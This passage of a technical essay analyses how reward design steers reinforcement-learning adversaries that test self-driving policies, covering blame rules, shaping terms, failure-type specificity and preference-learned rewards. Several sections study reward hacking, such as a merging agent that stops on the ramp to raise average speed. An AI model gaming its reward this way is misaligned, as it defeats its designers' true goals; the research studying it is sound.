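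The margin is narrow. To speed up training, Liu and colleagues add a distance-based reward that they describe only as small. If cutting in brought the adversary close enough to earn an extra half point of that reward, the undiscounted crash would break even, and any more would produce a net gain.

The calculation also assumes that each adversary maximises only its own return. If three adversaries pooled their rewards and each received 10 for the crash, one could lose 10.5 by cutting in and the group would still be 19.5 points ahead. Liu and colleagues describe each adversary as maximising its own return, which should prevent this, but one of their examples is puzzling. An adversary joins the main road from a merging lane at the right moment, and the tested car changes lanes in response and hits another vehicle. A merge would normally involve a lane change, so the adversary should have lost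 10.5. Perhaps the road layout carried the adversary across without a lane-change action.

Charging for every lane change is a simple way to discourage unfair cut-ins, but it also makes some effective failures unprofitable:

- An adversary moves into the tested car's lane 60 metres ahead and slows gently, and the tested car never brakes.
- The car in front brakes hard from a safe distance, and the tested car keeps accelerating. Kuutti and colleagues found this fault in their imitation network.
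- The tested car and an adversary move into the same empty lane from opposite sides, and the tested car has had plenty of time to see the other's signal.
- An adversary changes lanes early in the run, and the tested car causes an unrelated crash much later.

An engineer would want to see all four. Assuming the hard braking exceeds the limit, this reward gives the adversary that made the manoeuvre at most −0.5 for each.

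The reward also has a gap in the opposite direction, because it penalizes an adversary only for its actions, not for failing to act. If the tested car slows down for traffic and the adversary behind it holds its speed, the adversary has neither changed lanes nor accelerated. It therefore receives no penalty when it runs into the tested car, and it receives a reward of 10 if the simulator counts the contact as a collision by the tested car.

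Even with these limits, adversaries can cause many failures by positioning themselves well. On a simulated highway, a single STARS adversary made a D3QN network, the kind of driving policy used in the AED case, fail in 13.64% of runs. Three adversaries raised this to 58.24%. In one tactic they learned, one adversary drives in front of the tested car and another beside it, and the tested car crashes when it tries to overtake through the gap between them. The same tactics made a network trained with a different method, PPO, fail in only 3.67% of runs with three adversaries.

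### Allowing cut-ins from a safe distance

A less restrictive rule would charge for a cut-in only when it leaves the tested car too little room. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, take this approach, in a simulation with one tested car and one adversary on a two-lane highway. They call a collision *valid* if the adversary gave the tested car enough time to react, which corresponds closely to an effective failure. A collision is invalid if any of the following happened at any time before it:

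- The adversary cut in ahead of the tested car at less than the safe distance.
- The adversary braked while it was ahead of the tested car in the same lane, at less than the safe distance.
- The adversary accelerated while it was behind the tested car in the same lane.

Humeniuk and colleagues write these rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. In simplified form, the rule about cutting in is:

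◇[0, T] (cut-in ∧ unsafe distance)

The diamond means "at some moment", the brackets give the period from the start of the run to the collision at time T, and ∧ means "and". A computer can check each recorded run against the rules. The researchers calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they had labelled by hand.

The safe distance depends on both speeds. With the paper's settings, which assume that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it is:

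d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 10 + 0.2v_f + 5

The follower's speed is v_f and the leader's is v_l, both in metres per second. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the tested car is travelling at 30 and the adversary cuts in at 25, the safe distance rises to 38.5 metres. A cut-in 15 metres ahead is therefore acceptable in the first case but not in the second. STARS would apply the same penalty, 10.5, in both cases.

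At a highway speed of 25 metres per second, the safe distance of 10 metres is a gap of only 0.4 seconds. The formula allows the tested car 0.2 seconds to react, which may be enough for a machine but not for a person. Allowing one second would raise the safe distance to 30 metres. Humeniuk and colleagues based their rules on ISO 34502, but Dynasto can count a crash as valid even if the standard's competent and careful human driver could not have prevented it.

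The phrase "at any time before it" can also cause the opposite error, in which the rules reject a crash they should count. Suppose the adversary speeds up behind the tested car, overtakes it fairly and then drives steadily, and the tested car runs into it. The rules reject this crash because the adversary accelerated earlier, even though that acceleration had nothing to do with the crash.

### What the bonus of 30 is worth

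The validity rules affect the adversary through its reward, which has three parts. At each step, the adversary earns a shaping term for being closer than the safe distance:

closeness = (safe distance − actual distance) / safe distance

This is always less than 1, and it is 0 if the adversary is at or beyond the safe distance. A valid crash adds a bonus of 30. An invalid crash subtracts 0.2 for each metre by which the adversary was short of the safe distance when it began the unsafe manoeuvre. A run ends after a crash or 40 steps, whichever comes first.

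Suppose the safe distance is 10 metres and the adversary stays 6 metres from the tested car throughout. The adversary earns 0.4 per step. If it then brakes and causes an invalid crash, the penalty is 0.8 because it was 4 metres short of the safe distance. The table shows the return for several outcomes, both as a plain sum and with the discount factor of 0.95 that Humeniuk and colleagues used in training.

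| Outcome | Plain sum | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid crash at step 10 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Valid crash at step 40 | 46.0 | 11.0 |
| No crash in 40 steps | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Invalid crash at step 40 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Invalid crash at step 10 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Valid crashes have the highest returns in both columns, as they should, but the reward also gives invalid crashes positive returns. The penalty has little effect because two steps of closeness reward offset it. In general, if the shortfall stays the same, the number of steps needed to offset the penalty is one-fifth of the safe distance in metres. This holds however unsafe the manoeuvre was, because a closer cut-in increases the reward at every step as well as the penalty.

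An invalid crash is unattractive to the adversary mostly because it ends the run. An adversary that crashes this way at step 10 gives up the 12 points it could have earned by staying close for 30 more steps, while the penalty is only 0.8. An adversary that cannot find a valid crash therefore does best to stay close to the tested car until time runs out. Near the end of the run, it has almost no closeness reward left to lose, and an invalid crash at step 40 reduces its total reward by only the 0.8 penalty.

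Without discounting, staying close could earn more than the bonus for a valid crash, because 40 steps at a closeness of nearly 1 add up to nearly 40 points and the bonus is 30. At a discount factor of 0.95, those 40 steps are worth at most 17.4 points, so an adversary that can cause a valid crash immediately should always do so.

### Comparing Dynasto with a reward for every failure

Humeniuk and colleagues compared their approach with an earlier adversary by Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, which also used reinforcement learning but received the same reward for valid and invalid failures. They tested both methods on two driving networks, with the same limit of 4,000 test runs, and counted only distinct valid failures.

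The adversary with the validity-aware reward found more valid failures than the earlier adversary on both networks. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines its best attempts, also found more. This is more surprising because the genetic algorithm fixed all of the adversary's actions before each run and could not react to the tested car. Humeniuk and colleagues think the earlier adversary found fewer because its reward was less focused on valid failures. That is plausible, but the methods also differed in their training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

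The full Dynasto method adds a second stage, which replays the adversary's successful action sequences from different starting positions and speeds chosen by a genetic algorithm. With this stage, Dynasto found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than the validity-aware adversary alone. The gain came from searching more widely, since both stages used the same definition of a valid failure.

### Effective failures of the wrong type

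Dynasto found about 200 distinct valid failures for each driving network, too many for an engineer to study one by one, so Humeniuk and colleagues used an algorithm to group failures with similar sequences of events. They described each failure as a sequence, such as "the adversary cuts in, then slows down, then the cars collide", and measured how much two sequences differed by counting the events they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other.

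The result was about 12 failure modes per network. In some, the tested car changed lanes into a vehicle beside it. In others, it failed to brake for a slower car, or pulled in so close ahead of the adversary that the adversary hit it from behind. In one, the tested car copied the adversary's lane change and collided with it.

All of these crashes received the same bonus of 30. The validity rules checked only whether the adversary behaved acceptably, and in each case it did. A tester who wanted left-lane-change crashes would have to pick them out afterwards. The groups would not help much, because the event list records that a car changed lanes but not the direction.

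The best evidence on this point comes from VDARS, a later system from the STARS group. Qiu and colleagues used it as a baseline for AED and split its effective failures into three types. Liu and colleagues had already published overall success rates for STARS. In 11 of the 12 settings the two papers share, the figures for the three types add up to the published rate, within rounding. Both sets of figures therefore seem to come from the same runs, and the split shows which types of crash those runs contained. The table gives the highway results with two adversaries, as percentages of all runs. Value iteration and robust value iteration are planning methods that choose actions by calculating their likely consequences.

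| Tested policy | Left lane change | Right lane change | Rear-end | All effective failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 34.24 | 39.56 | 2.28 | 76.08 |
| Robust value iteration | 61.88 | 11.18 | 1.49 | 74.55 |
| D3QN | 25.81 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 27.75 |

One handcrafted reward produced a fairly even mix of left and right lane changes against the first policy, mostly left lane changes against the second, and no right lane changes against the third. The mix depended on the policy the adversaries faced, and the tester could not control it.

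The blame-aware adversaries caused no right-lane-change crashes with D3QN, but when Qiu and colleagues trained two adversaries on a reward written specifically for those crashes, the policy had them in 90.56% of runs. A tester who relied on the blame-aware adversaries would have missed this easily exploited weakness.

A stricter blame rule would not have helped, because these crashes were already the tested car's fault. Corso and colleagues treated variety separately from blame, and tested a different reward for failures unlike those already found. The Hazard Arbitration Reward gives an adversary that drives gently the same 10 points for a left-lane-change, right-lane-change or rear-end crash. Once the adversary can reliably cause one type, it gains little by looking for the others.

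## Why the search settles on the easiest failure type

An adversary can learn to cause only a neighbouring failure type even when the reward for that type is far smaller than the reward for the intended one, because return depends on how often a strategy works as well as on the size of its reward. Qiu and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning tends to converge on the most probable failure. A short calculation shows why, and how much a reward can overlap with neighbouring types before this happens.

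### The best mix is a single strategy

Suppose an adversary has one strategy for each failure type. Strategy k causes its crash in a fraction p_k of runs, and the reward pays r_k for that crash and nothing otherwise. If the adversary uses strategy k in a fraction q_k of its runs, its expected return is

J = Σ q_k p_k r_k

The fractions q_k add up to 1, so J is a weighted average of the products p_k r_k and cannot exceed the largest of them. The adversary therefore does best by always using the strategy with the largest product.

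Suppose an adversary receives a reward of 1 for the intended left-lane-change crash, which it can cause in 20% of runs, and 0.4 for a right-lane-change crash, which it can cause in 90%. Always trying for the left crash returns 0.20 on average, an even split returns 0.28, and always trying for the right crash returns 0.36. Each shift towards the right crash raises the return, so the adversary ends up causing only right-lane-change crashes, even though the reward for a left one is two and a half times as large.

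Real adversaries seldom concentrate this completely on one failure type. Against the value-iteration policy in the previous section, a single handcrafted reward produced left and right lane-change crashes in nearly equal numbers. This is probably because an adversary can see where the cars are before it acts. If the left crash is easier from some positions and the right one from others, the calculation applies to each position separately, and the overall mix of crashes depends on how often each position comes up.

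### How much partial credit is safe

The intended type wins only if its product is the larger one, which means

r_neighbour / r_intended < p_intended / p_neighbour

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. If the reward for a right-lane-change crash is 0.22, the neighbour returns 0.198 and the adversary goes left. Raising the reward by 0.01, to 0.23, increases that return to 0.207, and the adversary goes right on every run.

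The limit is lowest for the failures that are hardest to cause. If the agent could cause the left crash in 60% of runs, the reward for the neighbouring failure could safely be as high as 0.67. If it could do so in only 2% of runs, the limit would be 0.02, and almost any mistake in the code would push the reward above it.

Testers also don't know the success rates in advance, since the purpose of the test is to find out how easily the tested policy fails. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces misspecified rewards partly to users' wrong beliefs about the agent. A tester who assumed that left and right crashes were equally easy to cause could reasonably have thought a partial credit of 0.4 was safe.

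### What an entropy bonus changes

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, to stop the agent from settling too early. In the simplified setting above, the adversary then maximises

J + αH, where H = −Σ q_k ln q_k

H is largest when the adversary uses all its strategies equally, and α sets the size of the bonus. The best mix is no longer a single strategy. Each q_k is now proportional to exp(p_k r_k / α), which gives these results for the reward that pays 1 and 0.4:

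| α | Runs aimed at the left crash | Runs aimed at the right crash | Left crashes as a share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 1% |
| 0.16 | 27% | 73% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 58% | 14% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 18% |

The bonus brings back some of the intended crashes but never makes them the majority, because even an adversary that ignored its reward and tried both strategies equally often would succeed more with the easier one. A large bonus also wastes runs. If the adversary had a third strategy that never caused a crash, it would choose that strategy 22% of the time at α = 0.5. These percentages are only illustrative, because real algorithms usually apply the bonus to each action rather than to whole strategies.

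### Why closeness pays for every type

Even if a reward singles out one failure type, adding a shaping term can make it reward others. Cars have to get closer before any collision, so a term that rewards closing the distance rewards left-lane-change, right-lane-change and rear-end crashes, as well as cut-ins.

Suppose a reward gives 1 for the left crash and 0.1 for the right one, and the adversary's success rates are 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right. The expected rewards are 0.20 and 0.09, so the adversary goes left. Now suppose the reward also includes a closeness term worth 0.3 over a run that ends in a crash, and the adversary gets close enough to earn it only in those runs. The left strategy then returns 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26, and the right strategy returns 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The adversary switches to the right because it earns the closeness term far more often there. Even if the reward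 gave nothing for the right crash itself, a closeness term of 0.29 would be enough to make the right strategy better.

There is a way to guide learning without this side effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ the next one and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as how close the cars are. The term pays the adversary for moving closer and charges it for moving away. Added up over a run of T steps, with discounting, everything in the middle cancels:

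Σ γ^t F_t = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If Φ is zero in every state where a run can end, only −Φ(s_0) is left. The adversary cannot change where it started, so the shaping adds the same amount to every strategy and their ranking does not change.

Dynasto's closeness term does not have this form. It adds reward at every step, so 40 steps without a crash earned 16 points in the earlier example. With a potential-based term, no discounting and the same closeness of 0.4, the adversary would gain 0.4 for approaching, gain nothing for staying close, and lose 0.4 when the run ended. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to terms without the potential form. In one case, an agent meant to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop and collected the shaping reward repeatedly.

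The condition on final states is easy to miss. If a tester sets Φ to 1 when the cars touch and forgets to reset it to zero at the end of the run, every crash, of whatever type, earns up to 1 in extra reward. This reintroduces a reward for any collision through a term meant to be neutral.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term can change which policy is best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* list two later refinements, an extension to potentials that change over time and a version of the converse that needs weaker assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task, including changes that are not added terms.

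Adding a potential does not make a reward more specific. It preserves the ranking of adversaries under the rest of the reward, so if the reward gives 0.4 for right-lane-change crashes, the best adversary still changes lanes to the right.

### A replication study in which closeness steered the search

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haq and co-authors, who had reported that reinforcement learning found more failures than random testing. The tested system, TransFuser, is a neural network that drives using camera and laser-scanner data. The adversary controlled a car in front of TransFuser, a pedestrian and the weather, and searched for violations of six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting the car in front, the pedestrian or roadside objects.

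The original comparison used a less sensitive way of detecting collisions for the random tests. When Giamattei and colleagues removed that difference, the learning method's advantage over random testing disappeared. On a route with a left turn, the learning method found an average of 16.35 violations in four hours, and random testing found 15.35. On the other two routes, the gap was 0.15 or less.

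For most requirements, the reward was one divided by the distance to a violation, and a million for the violation itself. At each step, the program targeted whichever requirement not yet violated had just given the highest reward. It found violations of the easiest requirements first. It then spent much of its remaining time trying to cause collisions with roadside objects, because cars often pass close to signs and traffic lights and the closeness reward was therefore high, but it recorded no such collision. The requirements also overlapped. On the left-turn route, most collisions with the car in front also involved a lane violation.

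This is weak evidence about what a well-trained adversary does, because the program learned very little. It treated almost every situation as new, so it could rarely reuse what it had found. Giamattei and colleagues' follow-up experiment is more informative. They gave a neural network, DQN, the single goal of making the tested car collide with the car in front. The network was again rewarded for closeness, with between 0 and 100 per step, plus a million for a collision.

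On the straight and right-turn routes, DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the left-turn route it caused fewer than random testing, even though it learned to bring the two cars closer. Giamattei and colleagues attribute the difference to whether closeness coincided with collisions. On the right-turn route, the steering that closed the distance also drove the front car into roadside obstacles, leaving its tail in the lane, where the tested car hit it. On the left-turn route, similar steering closed the distance but seldom led to a crash.

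The reward almost certainly still ranked finished runs correctly on the left-turn route, since a collision gave as much reward as 10,000 steps at maximum closeness. DQN first learned to collect the closeness reward and did not learn to give it up within four hours. So the problem there was how the reward guided learning. A potential would not necessarily have prevented it, because the theorem of Ng and colleagues is about the best policy and does not cover how quickly training reaches it.

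The follow-up also shows how narrow a successful search can be. On both routes where DQN did well, it steered the front car into obstacles on the right. On the right-turn route, all the crashes happened on the long straight before the turn.

### Better adversaries and worse crashes

Reward hacking is when an agent raises the reward it trains on, the *proxy*, at the expense of what its designers wanted, the *true reward*. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how this depends on the agent's ability. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and managing a patient's blood sugar, and varied factors such as network size and training time. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

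In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Its designers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so it never completed its journey. The average speed still rose, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped one.

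The two-crash example has a similar tipping point. The left crash earns the adversary an average of 0.20 per run. With a partial credit of 0.4, the right crash earns more than that once the adversary can cause it in over half of its runs. An adversary that succeeds 45% of the time would average only 0.18 from the right crash, so it chooses the left one. With a little more practice it succeeds 55% of the time, averages 0.22 and switches. A tester who approved the reward after a short trial would see the intended crashes disappear in the full training run.

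More ability does not always make the problem worse. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine rewards caused no such decline, and in an arcade game the larger networks scored better by both measures. An adversary can also get better at causing the intended crash, and if its success rate rose from 20% to 50%, the safe partial credit would rise from 0.22 to 0.56.

Pan and colleagues sort their flawed rewards into three classes, and crash rewards can have all three flaws. In *misweighting*, the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions, as when closeness counts for too much. In an *ontological* error, the reward uses the wrong measure for a concept, as when the code treats contact with the front of the tested car as proof of fault. In an error of *scope*, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, as when it checks the adversary's conduct only in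 the last second before impact.

Pan and colleagues found that checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward is not a reliable way to catch a bad proxy. In most of their tasks the two were positively correlated, and hacking happened anyway. The invented reward also correlates with the true one. It gives 1 for a left crash and 0.4 for a right crash, while the true reward gives 1 and 0. If an adversary tries for both crashes equally often, the correlation is about 0.78, yet training on the invented reward still removes every left-lane-change crash.

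### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they put in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The table applies this to three possible adversaries and two proxy rewards. The true reward gives credit only for the left crash. One proxy gives 0.4 for the right crash, and the other gives 0.1.

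| Adversary | Proxy paying 0.4 | Proxy paying 0.1 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries for the left crash | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always tries for the right crash | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Tries for the left crash in a quarter of runs, otherwise drives harmlessly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first proxy is hackable because it ranks the second adversary above the first. The other proxy is also hackable, because it ranks the second adversary above the third. But the other proxy's partial credit of 0.1 is well under the limit of 0.22, and the best adversary under that proxy does exactly what the tester wants.

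Almost no proxy meets the definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The argument is simplest for agents that can toss a coin before each run to choose a policy. Suppose two rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. An agent can reach any return in between by tossing a weighted coin to choose between those two. For any other policy, one weighting of the coin matches its return under the first reward, and one matches its return under the second. If these weightings differed, a weighting halfway between them would give a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower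 return under the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two weightings must therefore be equal for each policy, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that choose each action from the current state alone. Their proof relies on return being linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. The same linearity is why the best mix of crashes was a single strategy. The result still holds among policies that score nearly as well as the best one, though in the example with a credit of 0.1 the disagreements among those policies would be very small.

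Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. A later definition by Laidlaw and co-authors, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to what a tester needs. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is an adversary that tries for each crash half the time and has a true return of 0.10. The proxy that gives 0.4 is hackable because its best adversary has a true return of 0, but the proxy that gives 0.1 is not, because its best adversary has a true return of 0.20.

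Skalse and colleagues see two ways to prevent hacking when optimising an imperfect reward: limit the policies the agent can choose from, or limit how hard it optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) surveys several proposals for limiting optimisation. Limiting optimisation works poorly for testing, because a half-trained adversary misses weaknesses. Limiting the policies is more practical, since testers control the scene and can decide what the adversary can do in it.

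### Paying for unfamiliar crashes

Several groups have tried to widen the search by paying less for crashes that it has already found. Corso and colleagues tested this at a crosswalk with two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians. Adaptive stress testing normally gives the same reward for every failure. They replaced it with

(w/m) Σ D(new path, path i)

The sum runs over m failures found earlier, and w is a weight that the tester chooses. To calculate D, the program divides both paths into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment and averages the distances between matching centres. A failure that follows a new path therefore pays more. Each search returned 25 failures:

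| Failure | Original reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Between the two cars | 0 | 6 |

In every failure found with the original reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian came too close to it. With the dissimilarity reward, the search found two faults that an engineer could fix: the lead car sometimes braked too little, and the second car sometimes followed too closely. This is a real gain from a simple change, but it comes from one scene, and the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures.

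Distance between paths is a poor guide to failure type, which may be why so many of the old failures remained. For example, two crashes might begin identically until, halfway through, the tested car drifts left in one and right in the other, ending 1.8 metres to either side. The paths end 3.6 metres apart, but the average distance between them, D, is only 0.9 metres. A copy of the left-hand crash moved three metres further along the road is the same type of failure, but its D from the original is 3 metres, so the reward counts it as more than three times as novel as the change from left to right.

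Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, combined a similar reward with a reward for blame. They trained 100 adversaries one after another and kept a collection of crash scenarios. Each adversary received a higher reward for a crash that differed from those in the collection, and for improper responses by the tested car under the RSS driving rules described earlier. After each round, the program added the new crash and, if the collection then exceeded 15, dropped the one most like the others. They measured how much crashes differed with dynamic time warping, which compares speed as well as position and can match two paths even if one unfolds more slowly.

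Cai and colleagues tested the novelty term on two driving systems, each making an unprotected left turn and passing a pedestrian crossing. The average distance between crashes in the collection was 210% higher than with the comparison methods. An increase is unsurprising because the adversaries had trained on that distance, but the crashes also covered a wider range of positions and, in all but one comparison, speeds. However, when the novelty term was added to a reward that already included a term for blame, slightly fewer crashes revealed a fault in the tested car.

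A novelty reward does not keep the search on the intended type either. Suppose a crash earns half the reward once it is in the collection. In the two-crash example, the first adversary targets the right crash, which has a return of 0.36. That return then falls to 0.18, so the second adversary targets the left crash, at 0.20. The left crash's return then falls to 0.10, and the third adversary goes back to the right crash. The collection now contains both types, as a tester interested in coverage would want, but only the second adversary targeted the intended left crash, and it did so because the return on the right crash had fallen.

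### Training many adversaries and sorting the results

Testers can also keep the same reward and train many adversaries on it, hoping that they get stuck on different strategies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this deliberately in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, training 100 adversaries from random starting points against each of two driving policies. They also turned off exploration, the random trying of actions that usually helps an agent escape a mediocre strategy. Each adversary settled on the first strategy that worked reasonably well from where it began.

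An algorithm then grouped the adversaries by the situations they tended to produce. It requires a threshold for how different two groups must be, but not an exact number of groups in advance. The researchers set the threshold from a rough guess at that number.

The tested car in this experiment was always trying to move left, and the three adversarial cars could only accelerate or brake in their lanes. Right-lane-change crashes and cut-ins were therefore impossible. Limiting the policies this way works however badly the reward is written, but testers must design a scene for each failure type and will see only the failures that scene allows.

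The scene still allowed a different neighbouring failure, in which the adversaries block the tested car until it gets stuck. Leaving aside a penalty for breaking traffic rules and a small term for speed, the adversaries received −100 if the car completed its lane change, 50 if it crashed, and about 0 if it got stuck. Compared with a completed lane change, blocking raises the reward by about 100 and a crash raises it by 150, so blocking earns about two-thirds as much as a crash. If a failed attempt at either one lets the car complete its lane change, trying to cause a crash earns more on average only when it succeeds more than about two-thirds as often as trying to block.

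The results fit this calculation. One tested policy followed hand-written rules about safe gaps and was hard to crash. Most of the adversary groups learned to block it, and it completed only 7.1% of its lane changes. The other policy, trained by reinforcement learning, crashed in 90.6% of runs. In ordinary simulated traffic, both had completed more than 99% of their lane changes. Training 100 adversaries still produced mostly blocking against the first policy and mostly crashes against the second, because all of the adversaries were trained with the same reward.

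### One reward per type

AED spreads the search across failure types by giving each type its own reward, while VDARS uses one handcrafted reward throughout. Qiu and colleagues reported that AED found close to three types in every setting, while VDARS typically found one or two.

Those figures are calculated in an unusual way, as a sum over each method's three rounds of training. The most common type of effective failure in the first round counted as 1. In each later round, Qiu and colleagues set aside the types already counted, took the most common remaining one and added its share of that round's effective failures. For example, a type that made up 15% of the second round's effective failures would add 0.15.

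This score measures how far each round concentrates on a new type, not how many types a method finds. In the value-iteration case from the previous section, right-lane-change, left-lane-change and rear-end crashes made up 52%, 45% and 3% of VDARS's effective failures. If every round had that mix, VDARS would score 1 + 0.45 + 0.03 = 1.48, even though it found all three types every time. An adversary that produced all three equally would score only 1.67. AED changes its reward between rounds, so it can score 3 if each reward mostly produces its own type.

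The success rates for each failure type are a better basis for comparison. Qiu and colleagues also tested a version of AED without its learned second reward, which isolates the effect of writing separate rewards. On the highway, this version produced the target failure type more often than VDARS in 17 of 18 comparisons. Against value iteration with two adversaries, for instance, it caused rear-end crashes in 53.33% of runs, compared with 2.28% for VDARS. On a simulated roundabout the advantage mostly disappeared, and it did better than VDARS in ten comparisons, worse in seven and the same in one. Separate rewards also require a separate training run for each type.

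In only one highway case, the left-lane-change case described earlier with D3QN and three adversaries, did the reward written for a failure type produce fewer of those failures than VDARS's general reward. All of the general reward's effective failures in that case were left-lane-change crashes. The general reward doesn't specify a direction, so it probably looks this specific only because those crashes were the easiest to cause in that setting.

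The success rates also don't show what else each reward produced. A set of rewards can cover every failure type even if none of them is specific. In the extreme case, a reward meant for left-lane-change crashes could produce only right-lane-change crashes, and vice versa. The two rewards would together find both types, but every crash would be filed under the wrong type. To correct either reward, a tester would have to lower the reward it gives for the wrong crash until that crash, however easy to cause, returned less than the intended one.

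## Learning a sharper reward from pairs of trajectories

The last stage of AED is meant to reduce the reward for unwanted crashes without anyone rewriting the code. Qiu and colleagues sort the crashes their adversaries have already caused into wanted and unwanted ones, and use them to train a second reward that gives the wanted crashes a higher return. This second reward is a *preference-based reward model*, a reward function fitted to judgements that one trajectory is better than another. The adversaries then train again with both rewards.

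### Where the pairs come from

Such judgements usually come from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and pick the better clip in each pair. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

AED uses the label on each crash to decide which of two crashes ranks higher, so it needs no separate comparisons. For the left-lane-change model, the positive examples are effective left-lane-change crashes. AED ranks each of them above every negative example, which is either an ineffective accident or an effective failure of another type.

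The adversaries for the different types train in parallel, and together they supply both positive and negative examples. In the invented table from the first section, three adversaries caused 100 crashes each, for a total of 75 left-lane-change crashes, 65 right-lane-change crashes, 40 rear-end crashes and 120 ineffective accidents. The left-lane-change model therefore has 75 positives and 225 negatives, which make 16,875 pairs. Regrouping the same crashes gives 15,275 pairs for right lane changes and 10,400 for rear-end crashes.

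These pairs are easy to produce, but they hold less information than their number suggests. All 16,875 come from the same 300 crashes, so one cut-in wrongly labelled as a positive spoils more than 200 pairs. A person or a program must still judge each crash. The paper's description of the positives suggests that Qiu and colleagues sorted crashes by what happened, not by which reward produced them, which avoids the misfiling described in the first section.

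### From returns to a loss

The formula that links returns to preferences is older than reinforcement learning. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model in which each item has a hidden strength, p, and item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. Strengths must be positive, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces each one with e^r, where the score r can be any number. Christiano and colleagues applied the model to trajectories by using the sum of the rewards as the score, and they compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Qiu and colleagues use the same formula:

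P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)), where R(τ) = Σ r̂(o_t, a_t)

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", r̂ is the learned reward, and o_t and a_t are what the adversary observes and does at step t.

Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the preference in the data:

loss = −Σ [μ ln P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂))]

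The label μ is 1 if the first trajectory is the better one and 0 if the second is. Qiu and colleagues always put the positive first, so μ is always 1, the second term disappears, and the loss becomes

loss = −Σ ln P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂)

Suppose the model gives a left-lane-change crash a return of 2.0 and a cut-in a return of 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the probability that the left-lane-change crash is preferred is 7.39 / 9.04, or 0.82. The loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the two returns were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

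Each pair changes the model in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.82 for the swapped pair and 0.18 for the correct one. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence on training.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

Only the difference between two returns affects the loss. Returns of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability as 2.0 and 0.5, so we cannot tell from the data whether a typical crash should earn 1 or 11. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread.

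In theory, the ambiguity can be harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if judges followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unlimited comparisons between complete trajectories would determine the reward except for rewards for events that can never happen and a potential-based shaping term whose potential is the same in every starting state. Neither changes which policy is best.

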